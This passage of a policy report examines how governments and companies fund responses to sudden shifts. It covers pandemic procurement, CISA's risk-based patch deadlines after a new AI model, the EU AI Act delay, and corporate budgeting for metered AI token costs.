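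Emergency buyers also often awarded contracts without competition. By June 2020 the US government had committed about $17.8 billion to COVID-19 contracts, and GAO found that about half of it had gone to suppliers that faced no competition. Britain's National Audit Office found that £10.5 billion of the £18 billion in pandemic contracts awarded by the end of July 2020 had also been awarded without competition. About one in ten companies that officials, ministers or members of Parliament referred to a "high-priority lane" for protective equipment won a contract, compared with fewer than one in a hundred others.

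The British health department wrote off £8.7 billion of the £12.1 billion it had spent on protective equipment in 2020–21. More than half of the loss came from falling market prices, because the department had bought at the peak. Some of that was unavoidable, since hospitals could not wait for prices to fall. The rest of the write-off included equipment that was defective, unsuitable for hospitals or more than they needed, and better checks could have reduced those losses.

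Some checks take almost no time. A federal committee created in March 2020 to track the relief money compared loan applications with government records and found $5.4 billion in loans to applicants with questionable Social Security numbers. Officials could have run that comparison before paying. Congress also controlled some spending without slowing the first payment. In the March 2020 law, it held back $300 million for vaccines and treatments until the health department certified that it was about to commit the first instalment and needed more.

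### After the emergency

When emergency money runs out, health agencies often lose the staff and equipment it paid for. The Congressional Research Service links emergency supplemental funding to cycles of growth and decline in public health capacity. CDC received $25.2 billion for COVID-19, but its regular public health budget has stayed close to $9.2 billion since fiscal 2023, without adjusting for inflation. By 13 May 2026, the health department had terminated 444 CDC grants with $5.78 billion still unspent.

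The Public Health Infrastructure Grant gives 107 state and local health departments about $5 billion over five years to hire staff and modernise their data systems. Most of that is one-time money from 2021, and when the grant ends on 30 November 2027, departments may have no money to pay the people they hired. A national system that tests sewage for early signs of disease was also due to run out of money unless Congress provided more, according to the Washington Examiner's *CDC wastewater surveillance funding drying up* (2026). US spending on Ebola fell by 99% in the five years before the 2026 outbreak, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Ebola Spending Plunged 99% in Five Years Since Last Outbreak* (2026).

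Recent reforms have done more about fraud and procurement than about this decline. In 2025 Congress extended the oversight committee to 2034, so its data tools will still exist for the next emergency. Britain's new procurement law, in force since February 2025, generally requires a public body to publish a notice before it awards a contract without competition. Another British law, passed in 2025, extended the time the government has to sue over COVID-19 fraud from six years to 12. Changes to the international health rules created a new alert level, the "pandemic emergency", and a mechanism to help poorer countries find finance, but the United States rejected them and has left WHO.

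### How far the comparison with AI holds

A capability shift in AI can resemble an outbreak. Nobody knows its date or size in advance, and a modest sum in the first weeks can help an organisation respond until more money arrives. The arrival of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 came close to this pattern, since it had a clear date and posed a specific danger. A department with a reserve could have paid staff to find and repair flaws while it argued for a bigger budget. Keeping a backup AI supplier ready applies Warp Speed's approach on a small scale.

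The health secretary can legally declare an emergency, but nobody has an equivalent power to declare that AI has made a plan obsolete. The closest federal reserve fund is the Cyber Response and Recovery Fund, which Congress created in 2021 with $100 million over five years. The homeland security secretary can release the money after declaring that a significant cyber incident has happened or is likely to happen imminently. A new model that makes attacks easier in general may not qualify, because it is not a specific incident.

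AI progress is also harder to measure than an outbreak. Health officials argue about undercounting, but they have laboratory tests and shared definitions of a case. Time horizons have wide error ranges and do not show whether a model can do a given agency's work. A reserve that paid out at a benchmark score would carry serious basis risk, because it might pay for a model that is good only at tests, or withhold money when a model with ordinary scores turned out to be excellent at attacking old software. For now, a named official who must publish reasons is probably a better judge than a formula, for the same reason that the Pandemic Fund's board moved faster than the PEF could have.

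Many capability shifts are also beneficial. If an AI system halves the cost of processing benefit claims, the agency loses savings by waiting, but it has time to compare suppliers and test the system on its own claims. Skipping competition would repeat the weakest part of pandemic spending for little gain. The British health department hurriedly bought years' worth of gowns at the prices of the time. Doing the same with AI would be a mistake because AI prices are falling quickly. Emergency rules make more sense for repairing software flaws, where delay helps attackers.

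Outbreaks usually end, but a new AI capability stays and other developers soon match it, so the cost of responding is mostly permanent. An agency that hires 50 security engineers with one-time money will face the same funding cliff that the health departments face in November 2027. It can pay the engineers from a reserve for the first few months, but it should add their salaries to its next annual budget request at the same time.

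## Changing compliance deadlines between cycles

A regulator can shorten a deadline within weeks because it does not need an appropriation to do so, but the people who have to meet the new date depend on budgets that their organisations set months or years earlier.

### Audits, renewals and phased duties

Many compliance deadlines recur on a fixed schedule. A certificate under ISO 27001, the main international standard for information security, lasts three years, and an auditor checks each year that the company still meets the standard. US inspectors general review their agencies' cyber security annually. New laws add further deadlines, often in phases. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, banned a few uses of AI from February 2025 and placed duties on developers of general-purpose models from August 2025. Most of its rules for high-risk systems were due to follow in August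 2026.

Organisations hire staff and book auditors around these dates. A regulator that needs a change between rounds can make it in several ways:

- An emergency order deals with one danger. On 13 December 2020, after hackers had hidden malicious code in network software made by SolarWinds, CISA told civilian agencies to disconnect it immediately and report back by noon the next day.
- A standing rule with an event-based clock fixes the number of days in advance and starts counting when something happens. Under a 2022 law, operators of critical infrastructure will have 72 hours to report a major cyber incident to CISA. But CISA first has to finish the detailed rule, and in April a lapse in its own funding was delaying that work, according to Nextgov's *Trump proposes cutting CISA election security program in FY27 budget* (2026).
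- A postponement moves a fixed date back. If the date is in a law, the legislature has to amend the law.

Event-based clocks save the most time, since nobody has to wait for the next review before acting.

### US cyber defence in 2026

On 3 April 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress to cut CISA's programmes by $707 million in fiscal 2027. Four days later Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. CISA had no regular funding at the time because money for its parent, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), had run out on 14 February during a dispute over immigration enforcement. Congress did not restore it until 30 April. The House Appropriations Committee's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026) reports that DHS was shut down for 122 days of fiscal 2026, a third of the year. According to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*,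 CISA had also not replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025.

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave DHS 30 days to issue binding directives on defending civilian federal networks. It also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where the government and AI companies would coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. It gave the personnel office 60 days to widen its hiring routes for cyber security specialists.

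The order provided no money. It applies "subject to the availability of appropriations", and it directed OMB to find out whether existing grant programmes had funds for AI tools that detect flaws. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested fiscal 2027 funding for the clearinghouse.

CISA issued its directive, BOD 26-04, on 10 June, three weeks before the order's deadline. Binding operational directives are compulsory for civilian agencies but do not cover national security systems (CISA, *BOD 26-04*, 2026). CISA argued that attackers' use of AI may shorten the time between the release of a patch (an update that repairs a flaw) and the first attacks on systems without it.

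| Date | Event | Days since Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2026 | Budget request proposes cutting CISA | –4 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | 0 |
| 30 April | DHS shutdown ends | 23 |
| 2 June | Executive Order 14409 | 56 |
| 10 June | BOD 26-04 | 64 |
| 16 June | FedRAMP brings its own deadline forward | 70 |
| 7 August | Agencies must have updated their patching policies | 122 |
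| 7 December | New repair deadlines take effect | 244 |
| 7 March 2027 | Cloud suppliers that have not complied lose certification | 334 |

CISA took 64 days to write the rule and then gave agencies another 180 to start following it. Agencies need some of that time to find and label every device that outsiders can reach. But over those 244 days, METR's time horizons would grow nearly fivefold at their recent pace. Regular budget money requested in April 2026 for more patching staff would arrive in October 2027 at the earliest.

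### Four questions about each flaw

CISA's earlier directives used simpler clocks. From 2019, agencies had 15 days to repair a critical flaw on an internet-facing system and 30 days for a high-severity one. In 2021 CISA created the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, a public list of flaws that attackers already use, and normally gave agencies two weeks to repair each new entry. BOD 26-04 replaces both directives. Agencies now sort each flaw by four questions:

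- Can an outsider reach the device from a public network?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?
- Can attackers reliably automate the attack, from finding targets to breaking in?
- Does a successful attack give total control of the software, or only partial control?

CISA publishes answers to all of these except the first, which each agency must answer for its own devices. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* gives the deadline for each of the 16 combinations, and the table rearranges them.

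| Exposed to the public? | Attack can be automated? | Attacker's control | Deadline if not in KEV | Deadline if in KEV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days | 3 days and forensic check |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days and forensic check |
| Yes | No | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days and forensic check |
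| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | No | Total | Next major upgrade | 14 days |
| No | No | Partial | Next major upgrade | 14 days |

A flaw with at least three of the four danger signs has a three-day deadline. A KEV listing alone limits the deadline to 14 days.

Suppose a department runs a file-transfer server that anyone on the internet can reach, and a researcher finds a flaw that gives an attacker total control of it. Each attack takes skilled manual work, and no one is known to have tried it. The department has 14 days to fix the flaw. On day 5, somebody uses an AI model to write a program that carries out the whole attack, which cuts the deadline to three days. The department can extend the deadline to 60 days by taking the server off the internet. On day 6, CISA learns of real attacks and adds the flaw to the KEV catalogue. The deadline drops back to three days, even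 if the server is off the internet, and the department must also check whether an attacker has already got in.

CISA's guidance recommends an hour-by-hour schedule for that check, according to Inside Privacy. Within two hours of the KEV listing, staff decide which systems to examine. During the first day, they save evidence that would be lost if a computer lost power, then install the patch. They study the evidence on the second day and finish a report by the end of the third. IANS Research's *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) notes that weekends count, so the deadline for a flaw listed on Friday evening is Monday evening.

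The law firm Wiley Rein called the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). It also said the guidance does not address flaws that have no patch or flaws that attackers use before CISA lists them. Kevin Greene of the security company BeyondTrust objected in SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* that the four questions cover the damage to one piece of software, whereas an attacker may use a minor device as a route to an administrator's account. BeyondTrust sells tools for controlling such accounts, but the point is sound, because two devices with the same answers can pose very different dangers.

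### The knock-on deadline for cloud suppliers

Agencies keep much of their data with cloud companies, so the directive soon affected FedRAMP's security reviews. FedRAMP (2026) announced on 16 June that its new rules on finding and fixing flaws would become mandatory on 7 December 2026, almost six months earlier than planned. A grace period that was to last until January 2028 will now end on 7 March 2027. FedRAMP will then revoke the certification of any service that does not follow the rules.

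FedRAMP could respond within six days because the rules were nearly finished. It had introduced them in August 2025 and tested a version with suppliers from February to May 2026.

Most certified services still scan for flaws once a month, so a new flaw goes undetected for 15 days on average, while the shortest deadline is three days. The new rules let a supplier reduce the danger instead of fully repairing the flaw, for example by making it unreachable from the internet, which helps if the supplier needs time to test a patch. But an agency that uses an AI model through a certified cloud service now has another reason to keep a backup, since its supplier could lose certification in March.

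IANS Research objected that each agency remains responsible for compliance even when a cloud service is certified, which undermines the purpose of a central review. FedRAMP has at least confirmed with CISA that suppliers who follow its rules will meet the directive's expectations.

### How large the proposed cut was

News reports gave several figures for the proposed cut to CISA. The largest, $707 million, is the gross reduction in the *Department of Homeland Security* chapter of OMB's budget request. The request also added about $321 million, mostly by moving programmes on weapons of mass destruction into CISA, so the agency's total would fall by $386 million, to $2.49 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026) measures this drop from the fiscal 2025 level, because Congress had not settled the 2026 budget when officials wrote the request.

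The changes by account also add up to the net figure. AFCEA's *U.S. Administration Proposes $707 Million Cut in CISA Programs* implies a fall of about $360 million in operations, and reports a fall of $69 million in procurement and a rise of $43 million in research. Nextgov's net figure of about $360 million matches the fall in operations alone. The 2027 request was $109 million higher than the administration's own request for 2026.

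None of this has taken effect. For fiscal 2026, the White House sought to cut CISA's budget by roughly $490 million, but Congress's bill gave the agency $2.6 billion, $268 million less than in 2025, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats. That bill included $20 million to hire critical staff. On 11 June, the House Appropriations Committee approved a 2027 bill by 34 votes to 27 (*Committee Approves FY27 Homeland Security Appropriations Act*, 2026). It would give CISA $2.35 billion, which House Appropriations Committee Democrats (2026) called a cut of more than $250 million.

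That is less than the $2.49 billion requested, but the 2026 law had already moved the weapons programmes to other parts of the department. If the House bill leaves them there, CISA's existing work would get over $150 million more than the administration wanted. Until Congress finishes the bill, the stopgap law funds CISA. The House passed that law by 370 votes to 48 (Edwards, 2026, *House OKs Stopgap Bill to Fund Government Through Dec. 11*).

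#### The reasons for the cut

The administration said the cut would return CISA to its core mission of defending federal networks and critical infrastructure. OMB accused the agency of waste, duplicating state programmes and censoring Americans through its work on misinformation. The details of the request partly fit this explanation. Cybersecurity Dive reports that it adds $66 million for a programme that monitors federal networks. The largest losses would fall on work with outside organisations, including a 60% reduction in penetration tests, in which CISA's staff try to break into an organisation's systems to find weaknesses.

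Jiwon Ma, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, argued in The Cipher Brief's *America's Cyber Strategy Has a Budget Problem* (2026) that private companies and local bodies run much of the infrastructure at risk, so its defence depends on the offices that the budget request would close. Executive Order 14409 strengthens that argument, because in June it directed CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools. Two months earlier, the request had proposed closing CISA's Stakeholder Engagement Division, which handles much of the agency's outreach.

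### Shorter deadlines with fewer staff

CISA argues that the directive saves work. Chris Butera, the agency's acting head of cyber security, said that only 1% of the flaws in agencies' systems needed repair within three days, while more than 60% could wait for the next system update. According to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*, Butera was confident that agencies could meet the three-day deadline despite staff cuts, and offered CISA's help with forensic checks.

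Some evidence suggests that deadlines work. Bitsight, which rates organisations' security, found in 2024 that federal agencies were 56% more likely than other organisations to repair KEV flaws by CISA's deadline. Federal agencies may differ in other ways too, but the directive that bound them to these deadlines did not penalise lateness.

Repairs are generally slow, though. Verizon's 2025 breach report found that organisations took a median of 32 days to repair flaws in devices at the edge of their networks, and fully repaired only about 54% of them. Verizon's 2026 report, as quoted by Tenable, which sells tools for finding flaws, shows that the overall share of flaws organisations fully repaired fell below the previous year's 38% in 2025. These figures cover many kinds of organisation, so they cannot show how federal agencies will perform, but they suggest that most organisations would need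 to change how they work to repair flaws within three days.

CISA has lost about a third of its workforce since the start of 2025, according to Axios. GovCIO Media's *DHS Budget Targets Cyber Workforce, Counter-Drone Capabilities* reports that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Congress the whole department lost about 8% of its staff during the shutdowns. At the end of March 2026, CISA employed fewer people than even the reduced 2027 budget request would pay for, so its immediate problem is hiring, which a bigger appropriation would not quickly solve. The acting director has told staff that CISA plans to recruit more than 300 people for critical roles, and Mullin said DHS would rebuild parts of the agency.

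Each department's own technical staff do most of the repair work. If a department finds 10,000 flaws a month and its team can repair 4,000, the team just keeps up. On CISA's percentages, 100 of those flaws need repair within three days, about 3,900 within 14 or 60 days, and 6,000 can wait for an upgrade. If the team shrinks by a third, as CISA's workforce has, it can repair about 2,700 a month, and the backlog grows by 1,300 a month.

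The smaller team could still handle 100 urgent repairs spread over a month, but they may arrive together. In three days the full team can make 400 repairs and the smaller one about 270. If a new KEV entry affected 300 of the department's machines, the smaller team could not repair them all in that time, even if it dropped all its other work.

CISA's 60% also depends on how attackers work today. A flaw can wait for the next upgrade only if attackers can't automate the attack. If AI automates attacks that now need a skilled person, those flaws would move to the 60-day deadline, and the department would have to repair all 10,000 a month. FedRAMP already tells cloud suppliers to assume that attackers can automate an attack unless the suppliers have evidence otherwise. AI may also help staff write and test repairs, but a department has to buy and approve those tools before they can reduce the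 backlog.

### Bringing the encryption switch forward

In 2022 the White House set 2035 as the target for moving federal systems to post-quantum cryptography. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December 2026 made that timetable more urgent. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the companies brought their own switch forward to the first half of 2027. They also said that the weaknesses do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, so organisations already know what to switch to.

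Three days earlier, the National Security Agency had urged the operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their own switch, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). A company can redirect its engineers at once, but government departments had already sent OMB their fiscal 2028 requests in September. Unless they can amend those requests before the President's budget goes to Congress, the regular budget round will not provide new money for this work until October 2028.

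The people who must pay for the change also can't examine the evidence for it, because the companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. The secrecy is reasonable, since publishing the methods would help attackers, but it means a finance office has to trust a claim that is expensive to act on. This is easier because Britain's cyber security agency has confirmed that the discovery is new and valid.

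A three-day deadline would not work for changing encryption, because departments must find every system that uses the old method and persuade suppliers to update theirs, while a patch usually replaces one piece of software. Waiting is risky even before anyone can break the old encryption, because an attacker can record traffic now and decrypt it later. Departments could start by listing their systems and deciding which hold information that must stay secret for longest. Existing staff can do much of this before new money arrives.

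### Europe moves its AI deadlines back

The European Union, by contrast, postponed its deadlines. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act, moved the main duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It moved the rules for AI built into products that EU law already regulates, such as machinery, from August 2027 to August 2028. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives 27 July 2026 as the date the amendment took effect, six days before the original 2 August deadline.

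The European Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, mainly because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were late. Under its proposal, the duties would have started a set time after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and no later than the new dates. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, which made planning easier, but the duties will now start whether or not the standards are ready.

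Companies could not safely plan on the delay while the amendment was still going through the legislature. A company that had booked auditors for August 2026 did some of its work more than a year early, while one that had counted on a postponement saved money. If this happens often, companies will learn to put off preparing. The delay also leaves job applicants and other people assessed by high-risk systems without the Act's main protections for another 16 months.

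The same amendment set a shorter deadline for a different rule. Its ban on AI apps that create fake nude images of people applies from 2 December 2026, about four months after the amendment took effect, as the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms. A developer can meet the ban by withdrawing or blocking a feature, whereas the high-risk duties require risk assessments, records and human supervision, which take longer to set up.

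## Company budgets and the cost of AI use

A company can respond to a capability shift faster than a government department because it can raise a budget without passing a law. Many companies still misjudged their AI spending in 2026. Uber gave its engineers two AI coding tools, Claude Code and Cursor, in December 2025, according to Futuriom's *Enterprise AI Profile* (2026). It spent its whole 2026 budget for such tools in about four months, as Angelo reported in *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months* (2026). On the usual company calendar, finance staff would have set that budget in late 2025, before most of the engineers had used the tools.

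Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 a month on each coding tool, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026), though many news stories treated the limit as a total for each person. Willison (2026) calculated that an engineer who reached the limit on two tools would spend $36,000 a year, about 11% of the median pay package for Uber's US software engineers. Uber could keep the tools running while it worked out new rules, whereas the Antideficiency Act would have made a federal manager stop when the money ran out.

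### Why the bill outran the budget

Companies buy much of their office software at a fixed fee per user, so a finance team can work out the cost by multiplying the fee by the number of staff. AI suppliers increasingly charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of a word, for both what the model reads and what it writes. According to Angelo, Anthropic has moved from a flat fee to charging customers for every token their agents use.

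Agents use far more tokens than chat does. They work in many steps, and at each step the model normally rereads the whole record of the job. If each step adds s tokens, then over n steps the model reads

s + 2s + … + ns = s × n(n + 1)/2

A chat question might use 2,000 tokens. An agent that takes 50 steps, adding 2,000 tokens at each one and rereading everything so far, reads 2.55 million, more than a thousand times as many. Suppliers reduce the cost by caching: they store text the model has already read and charge much less to reread it. But customers have to set this up properly. Developers at 15 businesses described their AI spending to Gergely for *The Pulse*, and at one of them a caching mistake had cost about $10,000 in a week.

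Managers also rewarded heavy use, which people in the industry called "tokenmaxxing". Uber ranked its teams by AI use, and the share of its developers using coding agents rose from 32% in February to 84% in March, according to Futuriom. At Meta, an employee built a dashboard ranking the 250 heaviest users, and some staff had agents do hours of research just to raise their rank (Huang, Brookhart and Patel, 2026, *TokenBudgeting*). A developer at a financial technology company told Gergely that the company's performance reviews rated people on how well they used AI. None of these schemes gave anyone a reason to choose a cheaper model. In May, Uber's president, Andrew Macdonald, said it was hard to connect the extra use with better features for customers.

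### Falling prices and rising bills

AI prices were falling steeply all this time. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It falls fastest when a level of performance is new, at about 66% a quarter, and about half as fast two years later. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what customers pay.

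A company gets that full saving only if it keeps doing the same work to the same standard, and many upgrade instead. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, but also finds that the newest models have become more expensive to run. Payment data in Roytburg's *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (2026) show that the prices businesses actually pay have fallen more slowly. The average price per million tokens dropped 41%, from a peak of $1.15 in March to 68 cents by September. At the 13-fold yearly rate, it would have dropped about 72% in six months.

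A monthly AI bill is the number of users times the tokens each one uses times the price per token. Suppose a company with 900 developers budgets for 500 of them to use coding tools, and the price per token then falls by 40%. The table shows the resulting bill if agents spread quickly and if use stays as planned.

| | Budget | Agents spread | Use stays as planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers using the tools | 500 | 900 | 500 |
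| Tokens per developer per month | 200 million | 600 million | 200 million |
| Price per million tokens | $1.00 | $0.60 | $0.60 |
| Monthly bill | $100,000 | $324,000 | $60,000 |
| Yearly bill | $1.2 million | $3.9 million | $720,000 |

If agents spread, the yearly budget runs out in under four months, but if they do not, 40% of it goes unspent while other projects lack funding. Spending matches the budget only if total token use grows by two-thirds, and nobody could have known the previous autumn whether it would.

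Token costs halved in the year to December 2025 while token use grew by 450%, according to a brief from the consultancy Bain that Rogelberg (2026) cites in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*. Together, those figures imply a bill 2.75 times as large.

Companies can also budget too much for AI. Roytburg reports that companies in the top 1% for AI spending cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August 2026, as suppliers lowered their prices and customers moved to cheaper models. A company that based its autumn budget on the spring's growth would probably have set aside too much. One that had signed a year's contract at March's average price would have been paying about 70% more than the going rate by September.

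### How many companies have the problem

The most widely reported figure comes from Cloudera, which sells software for managing data and running AI. It commissioned a survey of 1,500 IT leaders in September 2026, and 89% said their companies had limited or redesigned some uses of AI as token use rose, according to CBINEWS's *AI规模化困局* (2026). Those companies could have done anything from moving one chatbot to a cheaper model to cancelling their main project. The survey therefore shows widespread worry about token costs, but not that 89% of companies overspent or cut their total spending. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, 75% of respondents named governance as a barrier to wider use of AI and 45% named token and running costs (Tredger, 2026, *Rising token costs and governance force AI adoption strategy rethink*).

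Consultancies have published similar findings. In McKinsey's *Burning through the AI budget*, 93% of respondents had exceeded their AI budgets, and EY (2026) found that most senior leaders in a US poll were reconsidering their approach because of token costs. Both firms sell advice on managing such costs. The 93% figure also doesn't measure the size of the overruns, and a company with a small AI budget can easily exceed it.

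Huang and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a research firm, spoke to more than 50 customers of AI companies, many of them at an industry conference, and judged the stories about Uber and Meta overblown. They blamed poor incentives and lax oversight at those two companies, and found that at many organisations most employees came nowhere near their spending limits. These conversations are useful for learning how limits work in practice, but not how common overruns are, because the firm did not choose its contacts at random and people at an AI conference are unlikely to be typical. SemiAnalysis also sells forecasts of AI revenue to investors.

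Ramp, which handles companies' spending, records their actual payments. Its median customer spends $136 per employee a year on AI, while a customer at the 99th percentile spends almost $90,000, according to figures Huang and colleagues quote. Total AI spending is also very uneven, and Ramp reported that in April 2026 the median customer's monthly bill was $2,246 and the mean was $140,842. Payment records are more reliable than opinions, but Ramp's customers are keener on technology than most firms, and payments do not show what a company had budgeted.

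These samples are compatible. A company with 1,000 employees that spends the median amount pays $136,000 a year, so its AI bill could triple without worrying the finance chief, although the company would still count among the 93%. At the 99th percentile the same company would pay about $90 million, and a 10% error would cost $9 million. Serious overruns are therefore probably concentrated among the heaviest users, mostly technology companies. Others may join them as agents spread beyond software engineering. In *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, a Bain consultant said that token costs at the large businesses the firm advises were doubling almost every other month.

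### Budgeting for a cost that moves

Per-person caps are the quickest fix, because a company can impose them in a day. The largest possible bill is then the cap times the number of users. Among the companies that Huang and colleagues spoke to, caps ranged from $250 a month at a large aerospace manufacturer to about $2,000 at the payments company Stripe. The aerospace manufacturer's heaviest users spent their $250 in four days, and the company now lets people ask for more. A cyber security company uses softer limits of $800 a month for junior staff and up to $4,000 for senior staff. Anyone who exceeds their limit talks to a manager and keeps access.

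Caps stop a few people from running up very large bills, but they do much less to limit general growth in spending. In the overrun shown in the table, the average developer costs only $360 a month, so Uber's limit of $1,500 might hardly have reduced the bill. Changing how people use the tools can do more. A software company told Gergely that changing the default model had cut its costs by 30%. Uber improved its caching, changed its default settings and showed engineers what their use cost. Rogelberg reports that Naga, Uber's technology chief, said costs had fallen even though four times as many employees were using the most advanced tools, but did not say whether Uber was using more or less computing than earlier in the year.

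A company can use a central fund to pay for growth in AI use that it wants to allow. Finance staff leave part of the yearly budget unassigned, name someone to run the fund, and let teams apply for money during the year. *The 2027 AI budget is about inference, not licences* (Neely, 2026) describes a budget framework from Section, a company that sells AI training, which recommends a contingency of 25% to 30%. In the overrun above, a 30% contingency would have raised the budget to only $1.56 million, against a bill of $3.9 million. A larger fund covers more growth but ties up more money, as a health ministry's emergency reserve does.

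A rolling forecast is a financial forecast that staff update every month or quarter so that it always covers the same length of time ahead. At the end of March, the finance team drops the quarter that has just finished, adds one a year away, and updates its assumptions about users, tokens and prices. In the example, the team would learn in early April that the next four quarters will cost about $3.9 million. Executives could then find more money, restrict the tools or switch to cheaper models while $228,000 of the budget remained. An ordinary variance report would also have shown the overspending, but not the likely cost of the year ahead. The forecast does not authorise any spending, so overruns will continue unless somebody decides each quarter how to respond.

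Staged funding suits projects better than everyday use. The board approves a total for the year but releases only the first quarter's money. Before the next release, the sponsor shows whether the project has met a milestone agreed in advance, such as handling 20% of customer queries with no more errors than staff make. A committee then continues, expands or stops the project. Venture capitalists fund start-ups in stages too. Paul Gompers (1995) studied 794 such companies and found that investors released money in shorter stages when a company had fewer assets they could sell if it failed. AI projects usually have few such assets, so short stages make sense for them too.

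### Separating the target, the forecast and the money

Jeremy Hope and Robin Fraser argued in *Beyond Budgeting* (2003) that companies should abandon the annual budget, partly because it uses one figure as a target, a forecast and a permission to spend. Managers who know that their sales forecast will become next year's target have a reason to keep it low, and those who know that their cost forecast will become a spending limit have a reason to inflate it. As a result, the company gets an unambitious target and a misleading forecast.

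Beyond Budgeting separates these functions. The target describes what the company wants to achieve, preferably compared with its rivals. The forecast is what staff honestly expect to happen, and nobody's bonus depends on it. The company then allocates money as proposals arrive, based on their merits and what it can afford at the time. For AI coding tools, the target might be to fix software bugs twice as fast, while the forecast might be a bill of $3.9 million. Approving the bill would be a separate decision, so executives could approve half of it without treating the forecast as wrong.

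The Swedish bank Handelsbanken abandoned budgets in the early 1970s under its chief executive, Jan Wallander. It aims for a higher return on equity than its competitors' average, and compares costs and income across its branches. Equinor, the Norwegian energy company then called Statoil, dropped its traditional budget in 2005. Its managers can propose a project at any time of year, and the company judges each one against current forecasts and its own financial capacity. Huang and colleagues found that one large US airline now does something similar with AI costs. When it approves a project, its finance staff set aside part of the expected revenue for expenses, and token costs must come out of that money.

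These cases show that a large company can manage without an annual budget. They are weak evidence that dropping it improves results, because advocates tend to write about the successes. Handelsbanken is also known for cautious lending, which may explain much of its record. Comparing branches works well at a bank where they do much the same job, but a company with a single AI research team has no similar team inside the firm to compare it with.

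Few companies have abandoned their budgets. Theresa Libby and Murray Lindsay (2010) surveyed 558 medium-sized and large organisations in Canada and the United States. Most used budgets to control their managers, thought them worth the effort and had no plan to drop them. They were adapting their budgets, for example by revising the figures during the year. The survey relied on finance staff, who may value budgets more than other managers do, and it predates metered AI by more than a decade. But its findings fit with later case studies by Sebastian Becker (2014), who found that some companies that had abandoned their budgets brought them back.

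### How much money companies actually move

Changing the budget process achieves little if the money still goes to the same places. Using financial records of US companies and experiments with managers, David Bardolet, Craig Fox and Dan Lovallo (2011) found that people who divide capital among several businesses lean towards equal shares. The amount a business receives therefore depends partly on how many units the company has. A new AI unit may get roughly one unit's share, even if it should get far more or nothing at all.

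*How to put your money where your strategy is* (2012), a McKinsey study by Stephen Hall, Dan Lovallo and Reinier Musters, covers how 1,616 US companies with several businesses divided capital among their business units from 1990 to 2005. The correlation between each unit's share of capital in one year and its share in the next averaged 0.92, where 1 would mean that nothing changed. For a third of the companies it was 0.99. The third of companies that moved the most capital earned average shareholder returns of about 10% a year, compared with about 8% for the third that moved the least.

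That difference does not prove that moving capital raises returns, and the evidence that it does is much weaker than the evidence that companies move little capital. Companies with promising new businesses have more reason to shift capital towards them, and might have done well under any budgeting system. Good managers may also be more likely to move capital and to run their companies better in other ways. Over periods of less than three years, the companies that moved more capital did worse than those that moved less. McKinsey also earns fees from advising companies on moving capital. The data cover buildings and equipment, so they are of little use for understanding token bills that change within weeks.

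### The case against constant reallocation

If a company can move money at any time, managers always have a reason to lobby for it. The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts argued in 1988 that people spend working time trying to influence any decision that remains open, so a company can gain by closing some decisions. An annual budget closes spending decisions for most of the year. Beyond Budgeting replaces one season of bargaining with year-round bargaining, which may favour confident managers with friends in the finance department.

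Yearly budgets do not prevent lobbying, however. In a model by David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein (2000), managers of weak divisions lobby hardest because they have less useful work to do, and headquarters appeases them with extra capital. This would help explain the even shares that Bardolet and colleagues found. A company can limit lobbying by fixing review dates, publishing milestones beforehand and requiring the same short form for every request. Quarterly reviews under these rules probably lead to less lobbying than a central fund whose owner decides in private.

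Frequent reviews can also leave slow projects short of funding. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso (2011) compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which gives long grants and tolerates early failure, with similarly accomplished scientists on government grants with shorter review cycles. The institute's scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate, but also more papers that attracted little attention. The comparison could not completely rule out that the institute is better at spotting talent.

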